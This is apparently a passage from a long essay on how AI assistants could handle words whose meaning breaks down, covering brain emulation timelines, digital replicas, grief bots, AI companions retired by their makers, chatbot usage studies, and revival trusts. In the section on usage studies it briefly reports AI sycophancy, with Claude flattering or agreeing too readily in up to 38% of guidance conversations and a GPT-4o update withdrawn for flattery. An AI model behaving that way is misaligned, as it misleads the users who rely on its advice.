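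MacAskill and Moorhouse thought it fairly likely that AI would do as much research as all human researchers within a decade or two, or by about 2035 to 2045. That is at least 80 years before the neuroscientists' median date for a human emulation. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, AI would be doing most of the research for nearly all of the wait for an emulation. The survey's dates do not show how much help from AI its respondents expected.

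### What a tenfold speed-up would do

Suppose uploading a person would take 40 years of research without AI. If AI made all of the work ten times faster, it would take 4 years. If AI sped up only nine tenths of the work, that part would shrink from 36 years to 3.6, but the rest would still take 4, for a total of 7.6 years. If AI sped up only half, the total would be 22 years. Once the slow part takes up most of the total, even faster AI would save little more time, as the table shows.

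| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Ten times faster | A hundred times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 years | 0.4 years | 0 years |
| Nine tenths | 7.6 years | 4.4 years | 4 years |
| Half | 22 years | 20.2 years | 20 years |

Suppose, for illustration, that the speed-up starts in 2035 and makes the affected work ten times faster. The second column below is for someone who would otherwise expect uploading in 2066, forty years from now, and the third is for someone who agrees with the median neuroscientist.

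| Share of the remaining work that AI speeds up | Without AI, 2066 | Without AI, 2125 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2038 | 2044 |
| Nine tenths | 2041 | 2052 |
| Half | 2052 | 2084 |

The starting forecasts from Asimov Press and the neuroscientists are 59 years apart. If AI speeds up nine tenths of the work, they end up only 11 years apart, so someone who expects strong acceleration can largely ignore the disagreement. If AI speeds up half the work, they are still more than thirty years apart.

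This arithmetic assumes researchers do the steps one after another. In practice some steps overlap, and the project takes as long as its slowest chain of steps. One laboratory can develop better scanning while another studies flies, so speeding up the scanning may save no time.

### Which steps would stay slow

Tracing the wiring, writing the software and fitting the models are mostly computing, so AI could speed them up a great deal. It would also add researchers to a very small field. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

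The Wellcome Trust estimates that imaging a mouse brain takes about 100 microscope-years. A human brain has nearly 3,000 times the volume, so at the same rate it would take close to 300,000 microscope-years, or almost 30 years with 10,000 microscopes. Light microscopes that work on swollen tissue could be much faster, and a rich enough society could build more of them. The delay would depend mostly on factories and money, and AI might help with both.

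Recording from living brains is harder to speed up. To learn how one type of cell turns its inputs into outputs, a researcher guides a glass electrode into a single neuron and keeps the neuron alive while measuring it, and a fly has thousands of cell types. Researchers also have to record flies while they walk, groom and look for food, so that they can compare a model with real behaviour. Robots and better-designed experiments would help, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, but studying how a fly remembers something a week after learning it would still take at least a week.

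Trials on people would probably be the slowest step. A researcher can't ask an emulated mouse whether it remembers its old life. The first emulated person could answer, but her answer would be weak evidence, because a good imitation would also say yes. Nobody could compare the emulation directly with the original, since the scan would have destroyed her brain. Doctors could ask her beforehand to write down things that nobody else knew, then check whether the emulation knew them. But to test whether her character stayed stable for five years, they would have to run the emulation through five years of experience. That would take six months on a computer ten times faster than a brain, and 600 years at the speed of the Fudan simulation.

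Regulators might insist on such trials, but a clinic in a country without that rule might not wait for them. The woman with weeks to live might accept a treatment that nobody had tested properly. So a clinic could first offer a scan well before there was good evidence that emulation works, and the assistant would then have to deal with missing information as well as an unclear word.

The share of the work that AI could speed up therefore depends mainly on whether researchers must record living brains for each new species. If they can learn a general rule from flies and fish, nine tenths seems possible. If human brains need their own long series of experiments, the share may be less than half.

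### Evidence from brain mapping

Brain mapping is a good place to look for signs that AI is already speeding up this research, because AI has done part of the work there for years. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the latest AI methods have cut key tracing errors by a factor of ten or more, bringing the cost of corrections down to about the cost of imaging. The Wellcome Trust, by contrast, estimated that corrections cost at least 20 times as much as imaging.

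The two estimates for a mouse also show that a large saving in labour can bring a smaller saving in time. The total cost fell from at least $7.2 billion to $100 million, a factor of 70 or more, while the time fell from as much as 17 years to about five, a factor of a little over three. AI was only one of the three advances behind these changes. The other two, swollen tissue and coloured labels, came from chemistry and biology and made it easier to use fast microscopes.

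PATHFINDER can check about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. At that rate, one cubic millimetre takes about 15,000 hours and a whole mouse brain more than seven million. That would be a lot of work for a few hundred scientists, but if the tool worked without supervision, a thousand copies could finish a mouse brain in under a year. A human brain would still take about 21 billion hours.

These tools do one narrow task, so they give little reason to think that AI can yet plan the experiments that research on the worm has needed for forty years. They do fit the half-and-half case above, in which AI makes one step very cheap and the other steps then determine how long the work takes.

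### Preservation will be on sale first

These forecasts don't apply to brain preservation, which needs no emulation. Nectome, an American start-up, confirmed in November 2026 that it planned to begin offering preservation to people in mid-January 2027. Ámbito reports that Nectome sold about 50 places in advance between March and April 2026, for a total of $1.3 million, or about $26,000 each. The company would preserve the customer's brain and body after legal death. It doesn't offer to transfer anyone's mind to a computer, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone will recover a customer's memories.

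A customer could leave money in a trust and tell the assistant that manages it to pay for her storage and "wake me up when they can". For years the assistant would only have to pay the bills. Then somebody might offer to start an emulation from a scan that would destroy her preserved brain, ending any chance of getting it to work again. Her words would then be as unclear as "keep me alive" was for the woman at the clinic, but nobody could ask this customer to decide.

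## Copies without uploading: replicas, agents and companions that can be duplicated

People already talk to chatbots that speak as a particular person, without any brain emulation. Companies build them from people's interviews, recordings and old messages, and can run a thousand copies as easily as one. AI companions, which millions of people treat as friends or partners, are also software that their makers can copy, alter or withdraw. If these systems already leave words without a clear meaning, the date of the first upload matters much less. The four-part test for concept breakdown can show whether they do.

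### How closely a replica matches a living person

The simplest way to make a replica of a living person is to put a long record of her answers into a language model's prompt and tell the model to reply as she would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, did this for 1,052 American adults. Each talked to an AI voice interviewer for about two hours, filled in surveys and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again, because people don't always give the same answers twice.

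The best-known 2024 result was that the replicas matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, 85% as often as the people matched their own earlier answers. Park and colleagues have since revised the study, using a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. In the table, the error in the games runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

| Source of the predicted answers | Survey answers matched | Error in money games |
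|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, or its average choice in the games | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Replica given only demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Replica given the interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Replica given the interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| Smaller model, also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 0.24 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

Reporting accuracy as a share of people's own consistency makes the replicas look better than they are. The replica with the interview and surveys reaches 92% on that measure, but always guessing the most common answer would reach 75%. The replica closes about two thirds of the gap between that guess and the person's own consistency, which is a more informative figure. In the money games, the interviews and surveys didn't help. The smaller model had a lower error there, but only because it gave nearly everyone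 the same answer.

Other tests have had less favorable results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built replicas of people who had each answered more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and the replicas. On a scale where 100% means identical answers, the replicas scored 74.8%. Replicas given only 14 demographic facts scored 74.6%, and a model that knew nothing about the person scored 73.4%. Across people, the correlation between human and replica answers averaged 0.20, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence.

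Some of the difference probably comes from the questions. Peng and colleagues tested people on new material, whereas the interviews in the other study directly answered about one in ten of the scored survey questions and gave a basis for inferring about four in ten more. Better models may also explain some of it. When Park and colleagues repeated one of the checks from the 2025 study, their best-informed replicas agreed with their own person 73% of the time and with a generic replica 64% of the time, so they had captured something individual. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) gives more reason to doubt replicas that fill in personality questionnaires. It found that many models' answers stayed close to those they would give for anyone, and that a low average error could hide this.

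Companies are already building and using replicas despite these disagreements. Simile, a start-up based on the 2024 study, has raised $100 million to simulate people's decisions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) examines building replicas from the survey panels and customer records that market research firms and other companies already hold, and calls every such replica "a lossy representation" of the person. Executives have also started to use replicas to speak for them. In May 2025, AI avatars of the chief executives of Klarna and Zoom presented parts of their companies' quarterly results.

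### Agreeing and speaking through a replica

Suppose a furniture maker, Marta, lets a replica of herself answer customers' emails, and overnight it accepts an order for a walnut table. In the morning she tells her assistant to buy wood for everything she has agreed to make. It seems that "agreed" could cover only the orders Marta accepted herself or also those her replica accepted, so the assistant could include the table or leave it out.

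But people have made agreements through stewards, brokers and secretaries for centuries, and the way we already talk about those agreements covers Marta's case. If she gave the replica permission to accept orders, she agreed to make the table, even if she thinks the price is too low. If she only gave it permission to answer questions, she did not agree, though the law may still hold her to the order if she led the customer to think the replica could accept it. If a stranger built the replica and took orders in her name, that is fraud. In each case the assistant needs to know what Marta permitted, which it can look up or ask her.

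The accuracy studies are relevant to whether Marta was wise to give that permission. The replicas predicted choices about money no better than a guess based on the average person, so a replica with authority to set prices might make bad deals that she would have refused, though the deals would still be hers.

"She said" is a little harder, because people use it for two purposes. One is to report an official statement. Reporters write that a company said something when a spokesman read it out, and an avatar reading a script that an executive approved fits this use. People also use "she said" as evidence of what someone believes. If a journalist asks her assistant what Marta said about import tariffs, and only Marta's replica has ever answered that question, the answer is a prediction about Marta. The assistant can write that the replica gave the answer, which tells the journalist everything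 she needs to know. In the clinic case, by contrast, no wording would have told the assistant whether to buy the scan.

Copying does not change this much. If three copies of the replica deal with customers at once, two of them might promise the same slab of walnut. Marta has then made two promises and can keep only one, which could also happen to a careless shopkeeper without replicas. The clinic example was different because each of the two emulations had a claim to be the woman who owned the house. Marta's replicas have no claim to be Marta, and she can overrule all of them.

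Replicas of living people lead to deception, missing consent and poor predictions, but they seldom make a concept break down. One exception is "my consent", when people gave permission before replicas existed. An actor who signed away "all uses in all media" in 1995 was thinking of television repeats and videotapes. If a studio now generates a new film starring his replica, he could defensibly say that he never consented, and the studio could defensibly say that he did. Everyone knows what he signed, but nothing he had in mind at the time settles whether he consented to this. An assistant managing his contracts would have to decide whether to bill the studio or challenge its use of the replica.

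### What a dead man would have wanted

When the person is dead, nobody can overrule the replica. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) describes several services that offer such replicas. StoryFile plays back video answers that the person recorded while alive, so a widow who quotes one as her husband's words is right. Project December uses a model to generate new sentences for a small fee. Some start-ups in China charge as little as ¥20 (about $3) for a moving, speaking avatar, and one engineer there claimed to have helped more than 600 families "achieve reunion" for the annual Tomb-Sweeping Festival. *Digital Doppelgängers, Grief Bots, and Transformational Challenges* (Kelley and Blumenthal-Barby, 2025) mentions Sun Kai, who talks every day to an avatar of his dead mother.

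The best-known example in court came in May 2025, when an Arizona judge sentenced Gabriel Horcasitas for shooting Christopher Pelkey dead in a road-rage incident. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of her brother expressed forgiveness to Horcasitas in words she had written. She said she was not ready to forgive Horcasitas herself but thought her brother would have been. The judge praised the video, said he had heard the forgiveness in it, and imposed ten and a half years, a year more than the prosecution had asked for.

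Suppose Horcasitas later asked an assistant to write to a parole board that his victim had forgiven him. The claim would be false, because forgiving is something a person does, and Pelkey died without doing it. His sister made a sincere guess about him and presented it in a video with his face. Everyone in the courtroom could know this, so the word "forgave" kept its meaning, although the video may have given her guess more force than if she had said it herself.

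The meaning of "his wishes" is less clear. Suppose a man dies and leaves a boat that his will doesn't mention. His daughter tells her assistant to do whatever Dad would have wanted with it. Her brother has had a replica made from their father's emails, and when he asks it about the boat, it replies that the sailing club should have it. The assistant can treat this reply as a forecast of what the father would have chosen, though a fairly weak one, given how replicas of living people perform. If he never thought about the boat, there may be no right answer, but families and doctors faced that difficulty long before AI when they had to decide for someone who could no longer speak. The replica makes it worse because it always gives an answer, so a family that would once have had to admit it didn't know can mistake a fluent reply for knowledge.

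The meaning of "mother" becomes unclear when people start using the dead person's name for the replica. If the man who told his assistant to show his letters only to his mother has never spoken to her replica, his instruction excludes it. But if he has talked to it every evening for a year and calls it Mum, his past usage supports both readings, and the assistant must either hand over the letters or refuse. While he is alive, asking him should be enough. If he has died too, the assistant can't ask, but it has a good practical reason to refuse, because giving the letters to the replica also gives them to the company that runs it.

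How many users talk this way is an empirical question. Interviewers for the study *Remember You* (2026) asked users of such applications whether they explicitly defined the agent as the deceased, and whether long use had influenced their memories of the person. The question about memories also matters for the boat, because if a year of conversations changes what a daughter remembers of her father, she becomes a worse judge of whether his replica represents him accurately.

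### Could a replica be a way to live on?

These cases assume that the replica is not the dead person. A group of bioethicists has argued that it might still give that person some of what they wanted from a longer life. Iglesias and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension*, an article in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, start from Derek Parfit's idea that what matters in survival comes in degrees. They compare three ways in which a future being could be related to you:

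- It has your working brain, which keeps producing consciousness.
- It has a different body, but it is conscious and has your memories, beliefs and character.
- It has no experiences at all, but it talks as you would. They call this Relation-D, for "digital doppelgänger".

They use two stories to get from the first of these to the last. In one, you and an exact living replica are in danger, and you seem to have reason to prefer that the replica suffers the harm. That suggests the replica is not quite you. In the other, a missile is about to hit you, and a machine can scan you and build your replica in Alaska. The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks most of us would rather leave a replica than be obliterated without one. So we seem to care about the replica for our own sake, though less than we care about ourselves.

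Now suppose the only working machine makes a chatbot from everything you have ever written or said. Would you press the button for your own sake? Iglesias and colleagues are not certain, and expect readers to disagree. They suggest that we have the strongest reason to care about a being with our brain, less reason to care about a conscious replica, and less again to care about a chatbot. But each of these relations can be strong or weak, so the order can change. Their example is a writer with Alzheimer's disease who has not finished her novel. Her future self will soon have little of her mind left, so she might reasonably spend her lucid months training a chatbot to finish the book.

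The example works because a novel can be finished without its author there to see it. A chatbot can't see Halley's Comet again for her, because she has to experience that herself. They add that relationships may have value even when one side has no experience, as when someone keeps reading to a spouse in a coma. They conclude that a doppelgänger could be a "second-best" option for people who want to extend themselves but can't extend their lives.

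Other bioethicists replied in the same journal. Lazaridis (2025), in *Digital Doppelgängers*, held that doppelgängers will matter when they are conscious, and Häyry and Sukenick (2025), in *Digital Doppelgängers Cannot Be Ethically Created*, objected to making them at all. *The Authenticity Requirement* (2025) makes the strongest objection to the writer's plan, that using a replica to pursue such goals can defeat them. The doppelgänger can help her if she wanted the world to have the story, but if she wanted to have written it herself, every page it writes takes her further from that goal.

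An assistant could have trouble with her instruction "make sure I finish my novel", but it has a good deal of past usage to go on. Franz Süssmayr completed Mozart's Requiem after Mozart died, and people describe it that way rather than saying that Mozart finished it. So the assistant knows how to describe the book, and can ask the writer which of her two aims she cares about while she can still answer. The argument gives the assistant no reason to treat "keep me alive" as satisfied by a chatbot, since it leaves open that a doppelgänger may be in no sense a person.

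The plan could also produce more than one doppelgänger. D'Alessandro, Ford and Yankoski, in *I Contain Multitudes*, think no single design would meet all of these needs, and propose four: a family heirloom, a research archive, a public legacy and a project surrogate. Suppose the writer leaves a surrogate that recommends publishing her diaries and an heirloom, made from messages to her children, that recommends burning them. Unlike the two emulations quarrelling over the house, these are forecasts about one dead woman, and her executor can weigh them or ignore them both. They would become rival claimants only if a court or a family gave them standing.

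### What lawmakers found missing

Sebastian Porsdam Mann, a bioethicist who helped make the doppelgänger argument, told sciencenews.dk that no law stopped people from making a personalised model of someone without that person's consent (*Digital doppelgängers may extend lifespan*). Some lawmakers have begun to change that.

Since January 2025, California law has voided some contract terms that let a studio use a digital replica in place of work the performer would have done in person. A term is void if it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. The NO FAKES Act, a bill that members of the US Congress reintroduced in April 2025, would give everyone a right to control realistic digital replicas of their own voice and likeness. A living adult could license the right for at most ten years at a time, and after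 death it would pass to their heirs. Denmark's government proposed a similar protection through copyright law in 2025. In December 2025, New York strengthened its requirement for the heirs' consent to digital replicas of dead performers. It also passed a rule, in force since June 2026, that advertisements must disclose "synthetic performers", AI-generated figures that look like actors but don't depict any particular person.

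These measures don't change the meaning of "person", "dead" or "said". Lawmakers added a new term, "digital replica", and made consent more specific or gave it a time limit. So they mostly found a gap in the law on likeness, and one word, "consent", that could no longer cover everything companies wanted. They also moved faster than they did on brain death. Hollywood actors went on strike in July 2023, partly over replicas, and California's law was in force about eighteen months later. It helped that the actors had a union and that the studios needed them.

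The rules on replicas of the dead settle who may decide how a replica is used, not what the dead person wanted. An heir can license a replica to endorse a product the person despised. In *The Specter of Corporate Necromancy*, Zohny (2025) asks who controls the dead once such replicas exist. Heirs can be given that control, but how well this works depends on how they behave.

### Companions whose makers change them

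An AI companion usually has no original. It is a character that forms over months of conversation between a user and a model, and the company that owns the model can replace that model overnight.

The largest public reaction to such a change came after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for over a year. OpenAI removed it on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it after protests. In September, the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

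Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the first days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or similar tasks. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026. Among those that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, and 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent replacement. Both samples come from people who posted under a protest hashtag, and the first covers only 381 accounts, so they show how some attached users talk but are weak evidence about ordinary users.

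Those users disagree about what their companion is. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." For this person, Rui was tied to one model and vanished with it. Others think of the companion as something that a model runs. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a close reading of about 800 posts on Reddit forums about AI companions, describes users who moved a companion's "essence" to another company's service by copying over chat logs and character descriptions. Some users called the loss of a companion a death and then described a reincarnation, while others used "death" to mean that the loss was final.

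Suppose a man told his assistant two years ago to keep his AI companion, Iris, going whatever the company did, and now the company has retired the model. The assistant finds three ways to do this. It can leave him with the newer model in the same app, which has his saved memories. It can load the chat logs into another company's model. Or it can pay for developer access to an older version of the original model and load the logs there. The last option may sound like the real Iris, but companies keep changing models without renaming them. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much, and as of August 2026 the newest frozen version it offered developers dated from November 2024, making it older than the version many protesters had been talking to.

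"Iris" meets all four conditions here. A competent speaker could defend any of the three candidates, and the assistant could know every technical detail and still be unable to choose. The man kept calling her Iris through several updates, which gives a slight hint, but those changes were small. The choice would also affect which companion he gets and how much he pays. If he had always said that Iris was that model and nothing else, as Rui's user did, the name would still have a clear meaning, and the assistant should tell him that she is gone.

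The meaning of "lost" becomes unclear along with that of "the same one". He has certainly lost access to the old model, but whether he has lost Iris depends on which candidate, if any, counts as her. Asking the companion helps no more than asking the emulation did. In one post quoted in *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a user reports getting a reply from GPT-5 that it was not the same companion, but a model can easily give either answer depending on how the question is worded.

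Silently switching models in the middle of a chat is a simpler case. If a user thought GPT-4o was answering when it was another model, she was mistaken, and the company could have corrected her with a label on the screen. She lacked information, or was perhaps deceived, but she and the company agree on what "GPT-4o" means.

### Does it help that users know?

A sceptic can reply that hardly anyone confuses these systems with people. A married man who badly missed a companion he had deleted wrote on Reddit, "I know she was just lines of code." Eugenia Kuyda, who built an early chatbot from a dead friend's messages, said it was not about pretending someone was alive. If users know what they are talking to, the sceptic can say, their words have a clear meaning and only philosophers are confused.

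This reply mostly works for replicas of people. Someone who knows that there is or was an original also knows whom "she" and "his wishes" refer to, and most of the trouble arises when people haven't been told that they are dealing with a replica. But the reply doesn't address the man who has come to call a replica Mum. He knows it is a replica and still hasn't decided whether his instruction covers it.

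It helps much less with companions. Iris was software from the beginning, so people can know that she is lines of code without knowing which lines are her.

The sceptic's better argument is that little is at stake, just as nobody is harmed when fans argue for decades about whether a band with one original member is the same band. That comparison understates the feelings of some companion users, who describe grief as intense as mourning. Still, the man with Iris can experiment, because the assistant can set up all three candidates and let him talk to each, whereas the woman at the clinic could not try the scan and then go back. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users who thought a loss was reversible tended to get stuck in repeated attempts to fix it, so an assistant that keeps offering him another Iris may be prolonging his distress.

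He may also keep two of them. Then "tell Iris I got the job" has two possible recipients, who share the same memories up to the day of the copy. The assistant can ask him which one he means, or send the news to both.

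## What people ask assistants now, and how often such cases appear

Most of the hundreds of millions of people who use assistants want help with something like an email, a recipe or a maths problem, unlike the man who wants to keep his companion Iris going. Researchers have sorted millions of conversations with assistants by topic. The results show fairly well how much of present use is practical, but they are a poor guide to how often a word has no clear meaning.

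### What most people want help with

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), a team from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, studied one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans, from May 2024 to June 2025. To protect users' privacy, no researcher read the messages. A language model sorted each one into one of 24 categories after reading up to ten earlier messages, because a message such as "10 more" is unclear without the user's earlier request, in this case for activities to do with teenagers.

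| Type of request | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as tutoring, how-to advice and health | 29% |
| Writing, editing and translating | 24% |
| Looking for information | 24% |
| Making or analysing images and other media | just over 7% |
| Technical help, including programming | about 5% |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Games and role play | 0.4% |

The first five rows show shares in about July 2025, and the last two cover the whole period. Those five types make up nearly nine tenths of the messages, and the words in them seldom lack a clear meaning. A user who asks for a shorter version of her cover letter may dislike the result, but she and the assistant both know what "shorter" and "my letter" mean. A year later, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the three most common types were the same, and the share for images and other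 media had risen to 7.8%.

Personal questions are a small share of use on Claude too. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. In about 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health accounted for 27% of those 38,000 conversations, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and money for 11%, so relationship advice made up about 0.7% of the filtered set. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found that 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations met emotional or psychological needs. Companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5%.

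The figures are higher in other samples. Relationships make up 6.2% of the conversations in *ThoughtTrace* (2026). In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), health accounts for 10.1%, role play for 6.4% and mental health for 5.7%. The figures differ partly because Chatterji and colleagues counted messages, Anthropic counted conversations, and each team drew up its own categories. *Bowling with ChatGPT* also found that participants began with a narrow set of uses and gradually brought up more sensitive matters, so the personal share may grow as people get used to these systems.

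Neither Chatterji and colleagues nor Anthropic reports what share of conversations are about death or personal identity. The closest thing is a remark in Anthropic's 2025 study that some people talk to Claude about existence, consciousness and meaning, but we don't know how many.

In the 2026 study, Anthropic measured how often Claude was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed too readily or praised too much. This matters for anyone who hopes assistants can deal with hard cases by asking the user. The rate was 9% across all guidance, 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality, the topic on Anthropic's list closest to "Will I still be me after the scan?" In later tests on relationship advice, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6.

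### Why a topic is a poor guide

None of these studies counts cases of concept breakdown, and their topic shares can't substitute for a count. Most messages about death use the word clearly. A man who asks for help with his father's eulogy knows that his father is dead, and his message probably belongs under writing. The instruction to keep Iris going could easily be classed under products to buy or technical help. Counting only messages about relationships and personal reflection would therefore include many clear cases and miss some unclear ones.

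The samples also leave out some of the places where such cases are most likely. Chatterji and colleagues excluded people under 18, deleted conversations, and users who had opted out of sharing their messages for training. Both companies studied their own general-purpose chatbots, and Anthropic warns that use may be very different on apps built for role play or companionship.

### How somebody could count the cases

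Anthropic already has a method that could be adapted to count such cases. Its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes how three outside research groups wrote fixed questions, which Claude answered for about 250,000 conversations per group. The researchers received tallies and short descriptions, but not the conversations. Another group could submit the four conditions for concept breakdown as questions, such as whether the assistant would have acted differently depending on how it read the user's word.

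Claude would also need to be able to answer "can't tell" or "doesn't apply". Anthropic warns that if a question demands a judgment about every conversation, Claude will make one on almost no evidence. In its example, Claude is asked about users' attitudes to running and might answer that someone dislikes it because she asked for book recommendations. Similarly, if Claude were asked about unclear words and had no "none" option, it would report them in conversations where there weren't any.

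The rarity of true cases is a bigger problem. If one conversation in a million were a true case, a sample of 250,000 would contain none more than three times out of four. If Claude also wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in a thousand, there would be about 250 false alarms. Checks on ordinary categories give some idea of the likely error. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) compared a model's labels with a person's on 100 random conversations and found substantial agreement, but a check of that size would almost certainly contain no case of breakdown. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that only 35% of the conversations its classifier labelled as self-expression were labelled correctly, and self-expression is far more common than breakdown.

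So researchers would do better to look for the pattern directly. They could pick out conversations that mention replicas, companions, wills or consent, have Claude flag possible cases, have people read those, and weight the results back to all conversations. They would also need to read some unflagged conversations to see how many cases the search had missed. As a precedent, The Decoder reports that Anthropic searched about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment", in which talking to the AI hinders people from making their own decisions.

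Even a careful search would find only possible cases. Whether a word has lost its clear meaning depends partly on what the user had in mind and how she has used the word before. A transcript seldom shows either, so someone would have to ask her. Anthropic has suggested following up with people after Claude gives them guidance, to learn what they did with it. Interviewers could also ask them what they had meant.

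### One in a million

Until someone does this, we can only work out what a given rate would imply. According to Chatterji and colleagues, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, which is about 26 a week for each user, or 1,300 a year. The rates in the table are illustrations.

| Share of messages in which a word breaks down | Cases a week | Average wait for one user |
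|---|---|---|
| One in 100,000 | 180,000 | 75 years |
| One in a million | 18,000 | 750 years |
| One in 10 million | 1,800 | 7,500 years |
| One in a billion | 18 | 750,000 years |

If one request in a million were such a case, ChatGPT would get one about every 34 seconds, while a human secretary who dealt with 50 requests a day would wait about 55 years for one. Such cases can be rare per request and still reach assistants all the time, because hundreds of millions of people are talking to a handful of models. At that rate, a model would repeat whatever its company trained it to do in these cases thousands of times a week.

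The number of users has grown since. Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026), a Russian report citing Bloomberg, gives more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026. If each still sent 26 messages a week, the total would be about 31 billion, and one in a million would be 31,000 cases a week. These estimates may be too low, because OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

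The published data don't show whether one case per million messages is a reasonable guess. Relationships, personal reflection, games and role play together made up 2.4% of messages, or about 430 million a week at the 2025 volume. If a word lacked a clear meaning in one in 10,000 of these messages and in no others, there would be 43,000 cases a week, or about 2.4 per million messages overall. If it happened in one in a million of these messages, there would be 430 cases a week. The data don't rule out either rate.

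As in the earlier comparison of replicas and uploads, the count would be a poor measure of how much is at stake, and it would leave out instructions that become unclear only later.

### Instructions that last for decades

Assistants people use today may have to deal with future cases because people can give them standing instructions. Instructions that last a short time are already common. Sostav describes an OpenAI agent, Dots, that can prepare documents and watch for price changes on its own. A request like "Tell me when the flights get cheaper" will be over by the summer, but someone can also ask an assistant today to draft a will that may have to work forty years from now.

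A 45-year-old woman might ask an assistant for help with a will that leaves her house "to my husband if he survives me, and otherwise to my children in equal shares". Chatterji and colleagues' classifier would probably file her request under writing, where the meaning of words seldom causes trouble. But her executor may have to apply the sentence in 2066. If her husband's body died in 2060 after a destructive scan, and an emulation of him is running when she dies, it is unclear whether he survived her. The emulation inherits the house if it counts as her husband, and otherwise her children do.

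The meaning of "children" has already been unclear in a case that didn't involve uploading. Robert Capato, an American with cancer, stored sperm before chemotherapy and died in 2002. His widow had twins eighteen months later. His will named his three existing children and didn't mention any born after his death, although the couple had told their lawyer they wanted future children to have the same standing. When his widow claimed social security benefits for the twins, the US Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that their claim depended on whether state law would let them inherit from him if he had left no will, and the law of Florida, where he died, didn't.

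An advance directive is harder, because it takes effect only when the person can no longer decide, so an assistant can't ask what they meant. Suppose the same woman writes in 2026: "If I have no reasonable hope of recovery, don't keep me alive by artificial means." In 2066 she has severe brain damage, and a surgeon offers an implant to replace the damaged part's function. She would be able to talk to her family again but would depend on software for the rest of her life. "Recovery" could mean that she can talk again or that her own brain heals. "Artificial means" could include the implant, or only things like the ventilators and feeding tubes she had in mind when she wrote the directive.

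### A trust for one's future self

The documents that depend most on such words are the ones people write when they pay for cryonics, the preservation of a body or head at very low temperature in the hope that later medicine can revive it. Dead people can't own property, so customers who want money when they wake have to put it in a trust beforehand, usually a revival trust. Bloomberg Government's *Rich People Freeze Themselves, and Fortunes, for Future Revival* explains that this adapts the dynasty trust, which very rich families use to pass wealth down through several generations. House, a lawyer who draws up revival trusts, asks clients for at least $500,000 so that fees don't use up the money. Alcor, an American cryonics organisation, sets the same minimum for its model trust and directs people with less to a pooled version that starts at $25,000, according to Cryonics Archive's *Asset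 Preservation Trust*.

Few people have so far needed a way to leave money to their revived selves. In a 2009 lecture, Igor Levenberg, then a law student, expected this legal problem to become increasingly common within ten to fifteen years. A decade later, a review on the legal site Jotwell reported that about 250 people had been preserved and about a thousand had arranged to be. Alcor still keeps the body of James Bedford, the first person to be frozen, who died in 1967. According to EBSCO, nobody has yet been revived. Greenleaf Trust (2024) describes revival trusts as meant to last hundreds, if not thousands, of years, which only a handful of American states allow.

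The words "revived" and "me" have to keep a clear meaning for all that time, and specialists already disagree about "me". House treats the revived person as legally different from the one who died, partly because he thinks people can't be beneficiaries of their own trusts. Greenleaf Trust, in another article, describes a trust with a "sole settlor-beneficiary", meaning that the same person sets it up and benefits from it. Alcor's model trust is for returning assets "to you when you are revived".

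The meaning of "revived" is even less settled. Greenleaf Trust considers people to be in biostasis if they are legally dead and awaiting revival through cryonics or "mind files" (digital records of a person). Under that definition, a company that built a replica from a dead customer's emails could ask the trustee for her fortune. The trustee might pay if they read the definition literally, but would refuse if they had only cryonics in mind.

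Lawyers have several ways around this, and the main one is to appoint somebody to decide. Futurism's *Funds Frozen* reports that the law has no way to reverse a death certificate, so estate planners advise cryonics customers to name a trust protector, a person or organisation with the power to judge whether they have been revived. Another is to name somebody who can benefit in the meantime. The cryonics blog The Affordable Immortal warns that a trust with no active beneficiary may be invalid, and says many customers choose their cryonics organisation. This could give the organisation a financial reason to be slow to agree that a customer has been revived.

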